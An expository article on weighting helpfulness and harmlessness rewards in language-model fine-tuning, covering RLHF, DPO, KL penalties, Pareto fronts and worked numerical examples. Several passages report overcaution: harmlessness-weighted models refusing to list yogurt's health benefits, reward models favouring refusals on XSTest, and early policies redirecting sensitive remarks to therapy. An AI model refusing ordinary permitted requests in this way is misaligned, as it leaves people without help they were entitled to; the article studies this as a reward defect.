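# Weighting Competing Rewards in Language Model Fine-Tuning: Pareto Trade-offs and the Choice of Weights

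## Rewards, weights and the Pareto front

A language model is, in mathematical terms, a policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one. Developers first train it on a great deal of text and then fine-tune it, which means shifting the probabilities toward the responses they want. Much fine-tuning uses rewards, which are numbers that score a response on some quality, such as how helpful or how harmless it is. A response that scores well on one reward will often score badly on another. The standard remedy is to multiply each reward by a weight, add up the results and train on the total. Each choice of weights yields a different model, so whoever sets the weights decides how the model behaves, often without a clear idea of their effect.

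### Fine-tuning against one reward

Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so the reward has to come from human judgement, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version from OpenAI. The model writes several responses to a prompt and a person picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because people found it hard to give consistent marks on an absolute scale. They offered four responses at a time, though pairs are now more common. Choices are noisy too, and the researchers themselves agreed on the best of four responses only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

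To turn choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent and a gap of two gives 88. A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number instead of text. Developers train it until the gaps between its numbers predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Since only gaps enter the formula, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that it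 doesn't change the best policy either. So a reward of zero has no meaning of its own, and a response with a reward of 4 is not twice as good as one with a reward of 2.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the labellers saw, and training soon turns up strange text that scores well. Developers therefore charge for distance. They keep a copy of the model as it stood before this round of fine-tuning, the reference model, and measure how far the new policy has moved from it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the new policy's responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the new policy and π_ref the reference model.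 Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, scaled by beta (β). Suppose fine-tuning made the policy always give one response that the reference model would give one time in a thousand. The KL divergence would be the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. With β at 0.1, the change would have to raise the average reward by at least 0.69 points to offset the penalty.

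The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy with the highest reward would repeat its top-scoring answer. How much it matters depends on β, which varies widely in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001 and suspected that they didn't need the penalty. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two papers' rewards may be on different scales.

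Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute and is unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids it. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution to the objective above, which is a reweighted version of the reference model. Rearranging that solution shows that the reward of a response equals β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is now the optimal policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The probability of a human choice can therefore be written in terms of the policy and the fixed reference model. The developer can then fit the policy directly to the recorded choices, as one would fit a classifier, with no separate reward model and no fresh sampling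 during training. If people's choices follow Bradley-Terry, and there is enough data and model capacity, the result is the same policy that RLHF aims for.

### What a single reward hides

A developer could train on a single reward by asking labellers which response is better overall. This becomes difficult when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, as they do for a prompt from BeaverTails, a dataset in which labellers judged answers separately on each. The user asks what animals to hunt for fun. Lee and colleagues trained a model that takes the weights as part of its input. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals including deer, ducks, rabbits, elk, moose and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and refused.

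A labeller who must choose the best response overall has to decide how much information a given amount of caution is worth. Labellers may decide this differently, and the dataset records only which response they chose. After training, the resulting balance is somewhere in the reward model's parameters, where nobody can read it or adjust it.

Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. In ordinary conversations crowdworkers picked the more helpful response, and in conversations meant to provoke the model they picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so what they learned about one quality was systematically wrong for the other. Mixing the data worked better, especially in large reward models. However, early policies responded to almost any sensitive remark with advice to seek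 therapy or professional help. A bare refusal was enough for a very good harmlessness score, and the data contained no examples of refusing well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this, and that share effectively weights helpfulness against harmlessness.

Recent evidence on mixing is less favourable, though it comes from small models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The mixed models reproduced 57 percent of the correct judgements made by at least one of the two specialised models on helpfulness tests, and 62 percent on harmlessness tests. This is a demanding comparison, because two specialists that always disagree on a two-way choice will get every item right between them, and no single model can be expected to match that.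 The results for the harmlessness specialists are more informative, because they show that these models had learned to score refusals highly almost regardless of the question. On XSTest, a set of prompts that checks for excessive refusal, they ranked the right response first in 98.7 percent of the cases that call for a refusal and in 5.8 percent of those that call for an answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had already called a single mixed training objective unreliable, and its method separates the two judgements from the labelling stage onward.

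Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, measured how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in responses from Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. They scored each response with a separate reward model for each quality, then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). It was −0.51 on HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues built, and −0.61 on SafeRLHF. Lee and colleagues found about −0.65 on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, using a Llama 2 model not yet trained on either reward. On summarisation, with one reward for the quality of the summary and one for faithfulness to the original post, they found only −0.19. With a similar pair of summarisation rewards, changing the weights left the responses nearly identical. The correlation takes little computation, so it is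 worth checking before debating which weights to use.

Unlike the earlier figures, the −0.57 in *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, compares two rankings of the models themselves. Among strong reward models, those that ranked high at judging helpfulness tended to rank low at judging harmlessness.

All of these correlations describe reward models at least as much as they describe human values. Lee and colleagues noticed that policies trained on HH-RLHF with a heavy harmlessness weight refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness model that wasn't used in training gave them low ones. Listing the benefits is both helpful and harmless, so part of the measured conflict is a defect in the reward, and reweighting is the wrong way to fix it. The correlation is also −0.6 rather than −1, so many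 responses do reasonably well on both counts.

### The collective reward and the Pareto front

Suppose, then, that the developer keeps the rewards apart. A weight vector w is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each reward, that sum to 1 and state the relative importance of the objectives. The collective reward is the weighted sum

w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

and the name for collapsing several objectives into one in this way is linear scalarization. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the resulting objective as the expected collective reward minus β times the KL divergence. It is the RLHF objective with w·r in place of r, and the rest of the machinery carries over.

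In the earlier hunting example, suppose the full answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the answer with cautions scores 2 and 2, and the refusal scores 0 and 3. These scores are invented. At equal weights the collective rewards are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the answer with cautions is best, and it remains best while the weight on helpfulness is between one third and two thirds. At 0.7 the full answer beats it by 2.1 to 2, and at 0.3 the refusal does. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore changes which response is best, even though raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 does not. A KL penalty smooths such jumps because the policy then spreads its probability over several responses.

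A model's reward level on an objective is its average reward over its responses to a fixed set of prompts. Suppose four models are plotted with their helpfulness level on the horizontal axis and their harmlessness level on the vertical axis, with A at (4, 1), B at (3, 3), C at (1, 4) and D at (2, 2). B is better than D on both objectives, so there is no reason to deploy D. One model dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of A, B and C is dominated by another model. They lie along the outer edge of the plot and form its Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Choosing among the three requires a judgment about how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth.

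The Pareto front is defined over all possible policies, but a developer sees only the few that someone has trained, so Zhou and colleagues refer to an empirical front. A better training method can push the empirical front outward. Anthropic (2023) reported this for Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles to train a model. Crowdworkers who compared the resulting model with a standard RLHF model rated it higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer whose model is in the same position as D should look for this kind of improvement before debating weights.

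The trade-off still appears in newer models. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) contains fronts for Qwen3 and Gemma3 models over five weights between 0.2 and 0.8, and the methods that focused on maximising harmlessness typically reduced helpfulness considerably.

### From reservoirs to chatbots

Researchers in reinforcement learning were studying problems with several rewards decades before chatbots. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, argued that such problems need their own methods when reducing them to one objective is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a water reservoir that has to produce power, supply irrigation and avoid flooding. Engineers penalise floods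 and reward power, train a controller, look at what it does and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this search is half blind and may stop far short of the best policy, and that it lets engineers make a decision that in this case belongs to the government.

Later methods for language models commonly build on a form of the weighted sum published in 2023. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a question-answering model on a weighted sum of three rewards, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Changing the weights produced models that behaved differently. In the same year, Zhou and colleagues aimed to train a whole family of models, one for each weight vector, and proposed MODPO, a version of DPO, for training them.

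Anyone who trains on a collective reward must work out what the weights do, how to obtain the models, and which weights to pick. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power need not double the power. The same is true of helpfulness, because the reward level a model reaches may be far from proportional to the weight. The obvious way to obtain the models is a separate training run for each weight vector, but this is expensive, so much of the later research tries to cover many weights with a few runs, or with one. Some companies can state their priorities before training starts. Others will need to see the available trade-offs first and choose among finished models.

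## How a weight vector determines the policy and each reward

The rewards, their weights, β and the reference model together determine a single policy that maximizes the collective-reward objective, and a short formula gives that policy's probabilities. The formula also determines how fast each reward level rises or falls as each weight changes. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula still explains surprising results, such as a model becoming less harmless even though harmlessness has a positive weight.

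### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x. The objective for that prompt is the expected collective reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(y|x) × [w·r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. To find the best π, start with a guess. Multiply the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of its collective reward over β, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

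π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(w·r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(w·r(x, y) / β) over all responses, and every prompt has its own. Rearranging, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO and Zhou and colleagues for MODPO, gives w·r(x, y) = β log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this in place of w·r in the objective and π_ref cancels, leaving

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_w)

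The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_w is the unique optimum. If imperfect training produces any other policy, that policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_w. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends this quantity for comparing reinforcement learning methods.

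The formula reweights the responses that the reference model already produces. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.25, no choice of weights can multiply a response's probability by more than e⁴, about 55. So a response that the reference model produces once in a million times will appear at most about once in 18,000.

The weights and β enter the formula only as the ratios w/β, which are the unnormalised weights, λ. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), a β of 0.25 gives λ = (2, 2) and a β of 0.05 gives λ = (10, 10), which produce different models. A developer who reports the weights without β has described the balance between the objectives but not how strongly training favours high reward.

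Suppose the developer has trained one optimal policy per reward, each with the same β and the same reference model. By the same formula, the optimal policy for weights w is the product of these policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, rescaled to sum to 1. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, used this to combine trained models without further training. Mixed weights favor responses that are reasonably likely under every single-reward policy, even if they are not the most likely under any of them.

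### Four responses, worked in full

Suppose the reference model gives four responses to a prompt, each with probability 0.25, and their rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are A (1, 0), B (0.8, 0.7), C (0, 1) and D (0.2, 0.2). A might be a full answer with no precautions, B a careful answer, C a refusal and D a confused answer. The reference model's average rewards are 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.475 for harmlessness. Let β be 0.25.

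With weights of (0.8, 0.2), the collective rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.80, 0.78, 0.20 and 0.20. Dividing by β gives 3.2, 3.12, 0.8 and 0.8, and the exponentials are 24.53, 22.65, 2.23 and 2.23. The equal reference probabilities cancel, so dividing each exponential by their sum, 51.63, gives the new probabilities of 0.475, 0.439, 0.043 and 0.043. Helpfulness is now 0.475 × 1 + 0.439 × 0.8 + 0.043 × 0.2, or 0.83, and harmlessness is 0.439 × 0.7 + 0.043 × 1 + 0.043 × 0.2, or 0.36. The table gives the same calculation for other weights.

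| Weights (helpful, harmless) | A | B | C | D | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.663 | 0.298 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.907 | 0.226 | 0.60 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.475 | 0.439 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.835 | 0.359 | 0.40 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.199 | 0.542 | 0.199 | 0.060 | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.24 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.048 | 0.381 | 0.524 | 0.048 | 0.362 | 0.800 | 0.39 |
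| (0, 1) | 0.013 | 0.221 | 0.735 | 0.030 | 0.197 | 0.896 | 0.66 |

B ranks second for both specialists and clearly first at equal weights, where both levels rise. At (0.8, 0.2), harmlessness has a fifth of the weight and falls from 0.475 to 0.36. Helpfulness falls from 0.50 to 0.36 at (0.2, 0.8). An objective with a positive weight can therefore still fall below its starting level. In this example, both levels improve only when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.34 and 0.65.

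*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for weights of (0.75, 0.25), and finds that the model doesn't behave as intended. In the four-response example, those weights give levels of 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.40 for harmlessness. The user presumably wanted some harmlessness but got less of it than the model had before fine-tuning. The weights express a rate of exchange, in which the user will accept losing up to three points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness gained.

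The result also depends on β. With the weights fixed at (0.75, 0.25), lowering β from 0.25 to 0.05 raises harmlessness from 0.40 to 0.44, and lowering it further to 0.01 raises harmlessness to 0.65.

### How each level responds to each weight

Write Lᵢ for the level of reward i, its average over the prompts and over the optimal policy's responses. To find how Lᵢ changes with the weight on reward j, differentiate the logarithm of the formula for π_w:

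∂ log π_w(y|x) / ∂wⱼ = (rⱼ(x, y) − average of rⱼ for prompt x) / β

The average comes from differentiating log Z(x). Raising wⱼ makes a response more likely if it scores above the prompt's current average on reward j, and less likely if it scores below. Multiplying by rᵢ and averaging over responses turns the right-hand side into a covariance, so

∂Lᵢ / ∂wⱼ = (average over prompts of Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / β

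The covariance is taken over the responses that π_w gives to a single prompt. It is positive when responses that score above average on one reward tend to score above average on the other, and negative when they tend to score below average.

This derivative is taken with respect to one unnormalised weight, with the other weights and β held fixed. The effect on that weight's own reward is proportional to the reward's variance, so raising the weight never lowers the reward, and it increases the reward unless all the responses the policy gives to each prompt score the same. Every other reward rises if its covariance with the reweighted reward is positive and falls if it is negative. Covariance is symmetric, so raising the weight on one reward affects a second reward at the same rate as raising the weight on the second affects the first. At the reference model in the four-response example, the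 variances are 0.170 for helpfulness and 0.157 for harmlessness, and the covariance is −0.0875. A small increase in the weight on helpfulness therefore lowers harmlessness at a rate of 0.0875/0.25 = 0.35 per unit of weight, and a small increase in the weight on harmlessness lowers helpfulness at the same rate.

Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, measured such cross-effects on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. They approximated the optimal policy without training by drawing 16 candidate responses from the original model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(λ·r). Weighting only helpfulness raised helpfulness from −1.47 to −0.75 and lowered harmlessness from 0.25 to −0.35. Weighting only harmlessness raised harmlessness to 0.97 and lowered helpfulness to −1.86.

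The variances and covariances are computed under the current policy, so they change with the weights, and a reward's level is therefore not proportional to its weight. In the four-response example with all the weight on helpfulness, an unnormalised weight of 2 raises helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.79. Doubling the weight to 4 adds only 0.12, because most of the probability is already on A and B, which are nearly equal in helpfulness.

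Covariances can also change sign, which explains the odd effect of β at weights of (0.75, 0.25). At first, the push toward higher collective reward mainly moves probability from C and D to A and B, and harmlessness falls because C, the refusal, becomes less likely. Once C and D have almost no probability left, probability moves from A to B, which has the higher collective reward (0.775 against 0.75). B is also far more harmless than A, so harmlessness recovers.

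The relevant covariance is the one within each prompt. Suppose a test set has an easy prompt and a hard one, each with two equally likely responses. The responses score (0.9, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9) on the easy prompt, and (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) on the hard one. Across all four responses, the two rewards have a correlation of +0.8. But the policy can only choose between responses to the same prompt, where a gain on one reward is always a loss on the other. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation would wrongly predict that raising one reward also raises the other.

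Wang and colleagues also give the inverse relation, from reward levels back to weights, which a developer needs when starting from target levels. However, their theorem has a minus sign where their proof gives a plus, and it uses a covariance pooled across prompts.

### When the weights must sum to 1

Most developers don't move one weight alone. They raise one share and lower another, and the guarantee about a reward's own level no longer holds. With two objectives, adding a little to w₁ takes the same amount from w₂, so the two effects combine:

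dL₁ / dw₁ = (Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂)) / β

with the variance and the covariance averaged over prompts as before. When the rewards conflict the covariance is negative and both terms help. At equal weights in the four-response example the variance of helpfulness is 0.133 and the covariance is −0.075, so helpfulness rises at a rate of 0.83 per unit of weight. Moving 0.1 of weight should then add about 0.083. The exact figure is 0.076, from 0.644 to 0.721, and the small gap arises because the covariances shift along the way.

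The derivative can be negative if the covariance is larger than the variance of r₁. This requires two rewards that largely agree, with the second spread more widely. For example, suppose β is 1 and there are two equally likely responses, one scoring 0 on both rewards and the other scoring 1 on the first and 2 on the second. When the first reward has a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8, the collective reward of the better response is 1.8, and the policy chooses it 86 percent of the time. Swapping the weights lowers the collective reward to 1.2 and the share to 77 percent. The average first reward therefore falls from 0.86 to 0.77, even though its weight has quadrupled. The optimisation is working correctly, but less weight now falls on the second reward, which favoured the same response more strongly because of its larger scale. This is one reason to put rewards on comparable scales before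 weighting them.

Increasing one reward's share of the weight never lowers that reward relative to the other. As r₁'s share grows, the gap L₁ − L₂ changes at a rate of Var(r₁ − r₂)/β, which is never negative. Shifting weight toward helpfulness can still lower both helpfulness and harmlessness, but harmlessness then falls by at least as much.

The same arithmetic gives the minimum weight an objective needs to avoid getting worse. For a small move away from the reference model, harmlessness changes in proportion to w₁Cov(r₁, r₂) + w₂Var(r₂). In the four-response example, this is positive only if harmlessness has a weight of at least 0.36, close to the 0.35 that the full calculation gives at β = 0.25. If two rewards have equal spread and a correlation of −ρ, the minimum is ρ/(1 + ρ). This is between 0.34 and 0.39 for the correlations of −0.51 to −0.65 that Fu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues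 found. These figures are a rough guide, because real rewards differ in spread and a correlation over a whole dataset may mix prompts. But a developer who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.2 as a precaution should still expect it to fall.

Tests with random weights confirm that only a narrow range of weights improves every reward. Wang and colleagues drew positive weights for helpfulness and harmlessness at random and counted how often both rewards ended higher than those of the original OPT-1.3B. This happened 21 percent of the time with the candidate-sampling method and 35 percent of the time with reinforcement learning. Adding humour as a third reward narrowed the range further.

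### The optimal value is convex in the weights

The optimal value V(w) is the highest score any policy can reach on the objective, which includes the KL penalty. By the derivation above, it equals β log Z(x) averaged over prompts. Kim and colleagues use the fact that V is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. For a fixed policy, the score is a weighted sum of fixed reward levels minus a fixed penalty, so it is a straight-line function of w. V(w) is the highest of these lines at each w, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex.

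The line that touches V at each w is the line for the optimal policy at w, so the slope of V in the direction of wᵢ is the reward level Lᵢ. The covariances divided by β are the rates at which these slopes change with the weights, so the covariance formula and the convexity of V both describe how V curves.

In the four-response example, V is 0.615 at weights (0.2, 0.8), 0.557 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.639 at (0.8, 0.2). The slope of V as weight moves toward helpfulness is L₁ − L₂, which rises from −0.44 to 0.05 to 0.48 across these three points.

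Because V is convex, a developer who has trained only the two outer models can bound what equal weights could achieve without a third training run. V at the midpoint can't exceed the average of the two outer values, 0.627, and it can't be lower than the better of the two existing models' scores at equal weights, 0.497. The true value is 0.557. Kim and colleagues use such bounds to decide which weight vectors are worth training. The bounds apply only to the total and don't determine the level of each reward at the midpoint.

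A developer can also estimate V before training. Z(x) is an average over the reference model's responses, so the developer only needs to sample several responses per prompt, score them and average exp(w·r/β). *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this with a single reward for whether an answer is correct. With several rewards, the same scored samples can be reused for every weight vector. To estimate each reward level, the developer rescales the exponentials to sum to one within each prompt and uses them as weights to average that reward. The estimates get worse as β shrinks, because a few high-scoring samples then dominate the average and the best responses may be missing from the batch.

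### A rising total can hide a falling reward

Developers usually watch the collective reward during training, and for the optimal policy it always improves as the push gets stronger. Its rate of change with 1/β is the variance of w·r, which can't be negative. For a single reward the corresponding rate is its covariance with the collective reward,

Cov(rᵢ, w·r) = w₁Cov(rᵢ, r₁) + w₂Cov(rᵢ, r₂) + …

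and this can have either sign. At weights of (0.8, 0.2) in the four-response example, the collective reward climbs from 0.495 to 0.74. Helpfulness contributes a gain of 0.268 and harmlessness a loss of 0.023. The loss is less than a tenth of the gain, so a plot of the total would look healthy throughout, while harmlessness itself has dropped by a quarter.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived the same covariance rule for a single small training step, starting from the current policy instead of the reference model. They then trained language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on several rewards at once and tracked each reward. On short Python exercises, with rewards for passing the tests and for brevity, the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424. On news summaries, length fell from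 44 tokens to about 4 and coverage of the article's content fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness to the article rose because such short summaries have little room for error.

These failures only partly match the covariance rule. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the collective reward on 42 percent of the training prompts, far more than any other objective. Consistent with the rule, helpfulness ended below its starting value, while instruction-following gained 0.19. However, helpfulness fell by only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and its average covariance was very slightly positive. The summaries don't match the rule, because coverage collapsed even though its covariance was negative on only about 2 percent of prompts.

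Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the fact that the rule describes a single update rather than a whole run. This can't be the full explanation, because a run is a series of updates, and coverage should have kept rising if the covariance stayed positive. Either the covariance was briefly negative and averaging hid it, or the updates didn't follow the ideal step. The second is quite possible, because the rule assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others.

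The results also depend on the model, so a developer can't assume that weights that worked on one model will be safe on another. On mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and brevity, accuracy fell from its peak in most runs with two Qwen2.5 models. With Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, most methods improved all three rewards.

A reward can therefore fall either because the optimal policy for the chosen weights scores lower on it or because training did not reach that policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the closed form an idealised calculation and treats proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as one approximate way of reaching it. The approximation can be poor. Wang and colleagues applied the same positive weights to OPT-1.3B using candidate sampling and PPO. Candidate sampling raised helpfulness from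 −1.47 to −1.33, while PPO lowered it to −2.26.

The two causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one has occurred. If the developer reweights samples from the reference model and these also predict a fall in the objective's reward, the weights are the problem and the objective needs a larger share of the total weight. If they predict a rise, the developer should check the training run before changing the weights.

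### Pareto-optimal only if KL counts

The optimal policy for a given set of weights may not lie on the Pareto front. In the four-response example, equal weights give reward levels of 0.64 and 0.59, but a policy that always answered B would reach 0.8 and 0.7. That policy scores lower on the objective because it is further from the reference model. Its KL divergence is log 4, about 1.39, and the penalty reduces its score from 0.75 to 0.40. The optimal policy has a divergence of only 0.24 and scores 0.56.

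No other policy can match or beat the optimum on every reward without moving further from the reference model. If one could, it would score at least as high on the objective, which is impossible because the optimum is unique. The optimum is therefore Pareto-optimal when closeness to the reference model counts as an objective alongside the rewards. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the result for a single reward, where the KL-penalised optimum has the highest reward of all policies with the same or lower KL divergence from the reference model.

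Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern in a synthetic problem where they knew the true front. Their method maximises one objective, with a KL penalty, while keeping the others at or above minimum levels. The resulting policies moved from the reference policy toward the front, and the strength of the penalty determined how close they came.

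Whether the remaining distance is a loss depends on how much the developer trusts the rewards, since the penalty is meant to guard against unreliable high scores. Comparing two models by reward alone can therefore mislead, because one may look dominant only because it was trained with a weaker penalty.

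## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Two published claims seem to conflict on whether training models for many weight vectors can reach every worthwhile trade-off between the rewards. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed linear weights provably miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, where it bends inward toward worse levels. Wang and colleagues state in the MAP paper that linear weights are enough to capture the whole front. The two claims rest on different assumptions about which policies are available.

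### Three options and a coin toss

The argument against fixed weights is geometric. With two objectives, a weight vector defines a family of parallel lines, and all points on a line have the same weighted sum. Maximising the sum means sliding the line outward until it is about to leave the set of achievable levels. The last point it touches is always on an outward bulge of the set, never in a dent.

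Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front if the model must always give the same response. With weights of w₁ on helpfulness and 1 − w₁ on harmlessness, their weighted sums are w₁, 0.4 and 1 − w₁. At least one of w₁ and 1 − w₁ is 0.5 or more, so no weights select the middle response.

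But a language model can answer at random. If it gives each of the two extreme responses half the time, it averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the middle response on both objectives. With such mixing allowed, the middle response is no longer on the Pareto front, so a weighted sum loses no average reward by never selecting it.

The same reasoning applies to any set of responses. A reward level is an average, so a policy that follows one model with probability p and another the rest of the time has levels on the straight line between theirs, at the point that gives the first model weight p. The achievable levels therefore form a convex set. Every point on the front of a convex set has a line through it that keeps the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives non-negative weights for which the point is optimal. This still holds with a KL penalty, because a mixture's divergence from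 the reference model is never more than the weighted average of the two models' divergences.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of achievable trade-offs is convex even in a harder setting, where a policy makes a long series of decisions and each may depend only on the current state. They observe that researchers had considered such sets irregular for more than a decade, and had thought linear weights too weak mainly for that reason. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that strictly positive weights recover all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others, if policies may be probabilistic. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can achieve any trade-off among K objectives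 that a developer could sensibly prefer.

### When mixing is not available or not wanted

The convexity proof assumes that every mixture of policies is available. A network of limited capacity may be able to represent two policies but not their mixture, since averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their output probabilities. Lu and colleagues make a related point when they call the mapping from a language model's parameters to its objectives highly non-linear. But non-linearity alone doesn't make the front non-convex, because a network that could represent every policy would have a convex set of achievable levels however non-linear the mapping was. Their argument shows what follows if the front has non-convex regions, but doesn't establish whether the fronts of real language models have them.

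A developer can look for dents in a set of trained models by checking whether any model falls short of the straight line between two others. If one does, sending each prompt at random to one of those two gives better averages on both objectives. This fills the dent but requires running two models.

Average reward is sometimes the wrong target. The coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5), but half the users get an answer with no precautions and the other half get a refusal, so no one receives a response with those scores. A company that wants every response to be reasonably helpful and reasonably harmless should prefer the middle option. No weights will produce it, so the company has to change the reward. If it scores each response by the lower of its two rewards, the three options score 0, 0.4 and 0, and training favours the middle one.

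### What MAP's theorem establishes

Theorem 3 of the MAP paper says that two sets of reward levels are identical. One contains the levels a developer can reach by training, with a KL penalty, on any reward function at all. The other contains the levels reachable with non-negative weighted sums of the chosen rewards. (The theorem adds that MAP's own procedure, which starts from target levels, reaches the same set.)

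This is false as worded, as an example with one reward shows. Suppose the reference model gives two responses with equal probability, one scoring 0 and the other 1, so its level is 0.5. Training on −r with β = 1 lowers the level to 0.27. No non-negative weight on r can produce that result, because such a weight either raises the level or leaves it at 0.5.

The theorem does hold for the frontier. Any policy's scores, whatever reward it was trained on, can be treated as minimum targets. Among all policies that meet those targets, the one closest to the reference model has the exponential form described in the previous section, with non-negative weights. That policy scores at least as high as the original on every reward and has moved no further from the reference model. So a developer gains nothing on the chosen rewards by training on another function instead of a weighted sum. At the extreme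 edge of the frontier, finite weights can only approach the target. For example, the pure coin toss gives the middle response a probability of zero, which a weighted sum approaches only as its weights grow without limit.

Wang and colleagues also let the weights be any size. A developer who instead fixes β and makes the weights sum to 1 can trace only a single curve of trade-offs between two objectives. To reach other trade-offs, the developer has to vary β as well.

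### Why most weights lead to the extremes

A trade-off can be reachable in theory but very hard to hit. In the three-option example without a KL penalty, any weight on helpfulness above 0.5 produces the full answer every time, and any weight below 0.5 produces the refusal. At exactly 0.5, all mixtures of the two tie, and training could stop at any of them. Lu, Herman and Yu attribute much of the poor record of linear weights to this problem. Almost all weights lead to a deterministic policy at a corner of the achievable set, and the few that don't must be set so exactly that a tiny error leads back to a corner.

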